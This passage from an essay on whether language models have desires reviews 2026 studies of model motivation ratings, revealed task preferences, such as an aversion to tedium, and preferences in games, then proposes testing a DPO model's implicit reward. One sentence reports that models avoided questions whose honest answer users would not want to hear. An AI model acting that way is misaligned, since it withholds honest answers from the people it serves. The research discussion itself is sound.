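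Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, asked five models how motivated they were to do various tasks. The models tended to perform better on tasks they rated higher, with average correlations of 0.33 to 0.41, and to choose those tasks when they had to pick one of two and carry it out. The reply to readers of *Do LLMs Have Desires?* points out that a model's rating may only predict how well it will do. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues varied the tasks themselves, whereas Zhou and Ackerman kept the task the same and changed only what depended on it.

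Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested 20 models and also had them perform the tasks they chose. The paper defines a preference as a stable disposition to choose, which is close to the simple dispositional theory. The models tended to choose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear. More capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences.

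Nearly every model most preferred questions that the researchers had inferred from texts the models wrote when free to choose any topic. Wang and colleagues call this a preference for leisure, but it could also be the problem of commonness again, since the models chose prompts that call for the text they were already most likely to write. The aversion to tedium is harder to explain that way. Wang and colleagues argue that training often rewards models for doing tedious work, so the aversion doesn't obviously come from the training objective. If they are right, a reward recovered from a model's preference training could miss some of what the model is disposed to choose.

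Models' answers to questions about their preferences can also differ from their choices in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers and used them to predict choices in the last round of several games, where the models had no later round to plan for. The most consistent mismatch between predictions and choices was in how much the models themselves earned. An interpretivist has to make sense of all this evidence together. The best account of a model might be that it has firm opinions about which charities are better, dislikes tedium and has little interest in its own earnings, even if its stated preferences suggest otherwise.

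These methods could also test the implicit reward. A researcher could take an open DPO model whose reference is public, find outcomes that the implicit reward and the model's own probabilities rank in opposite orders, and see which ranking better predicts the model's persistence. If the implicit reward did better, something inside the model would probably be tracking the direction of its training and would be worth looking for. The log-ratio itself would still not be the desire, because file A and file B would pursue every outcome with equal persistence. Where their implicit rewards disagree, at most one reward could predict what both files do.
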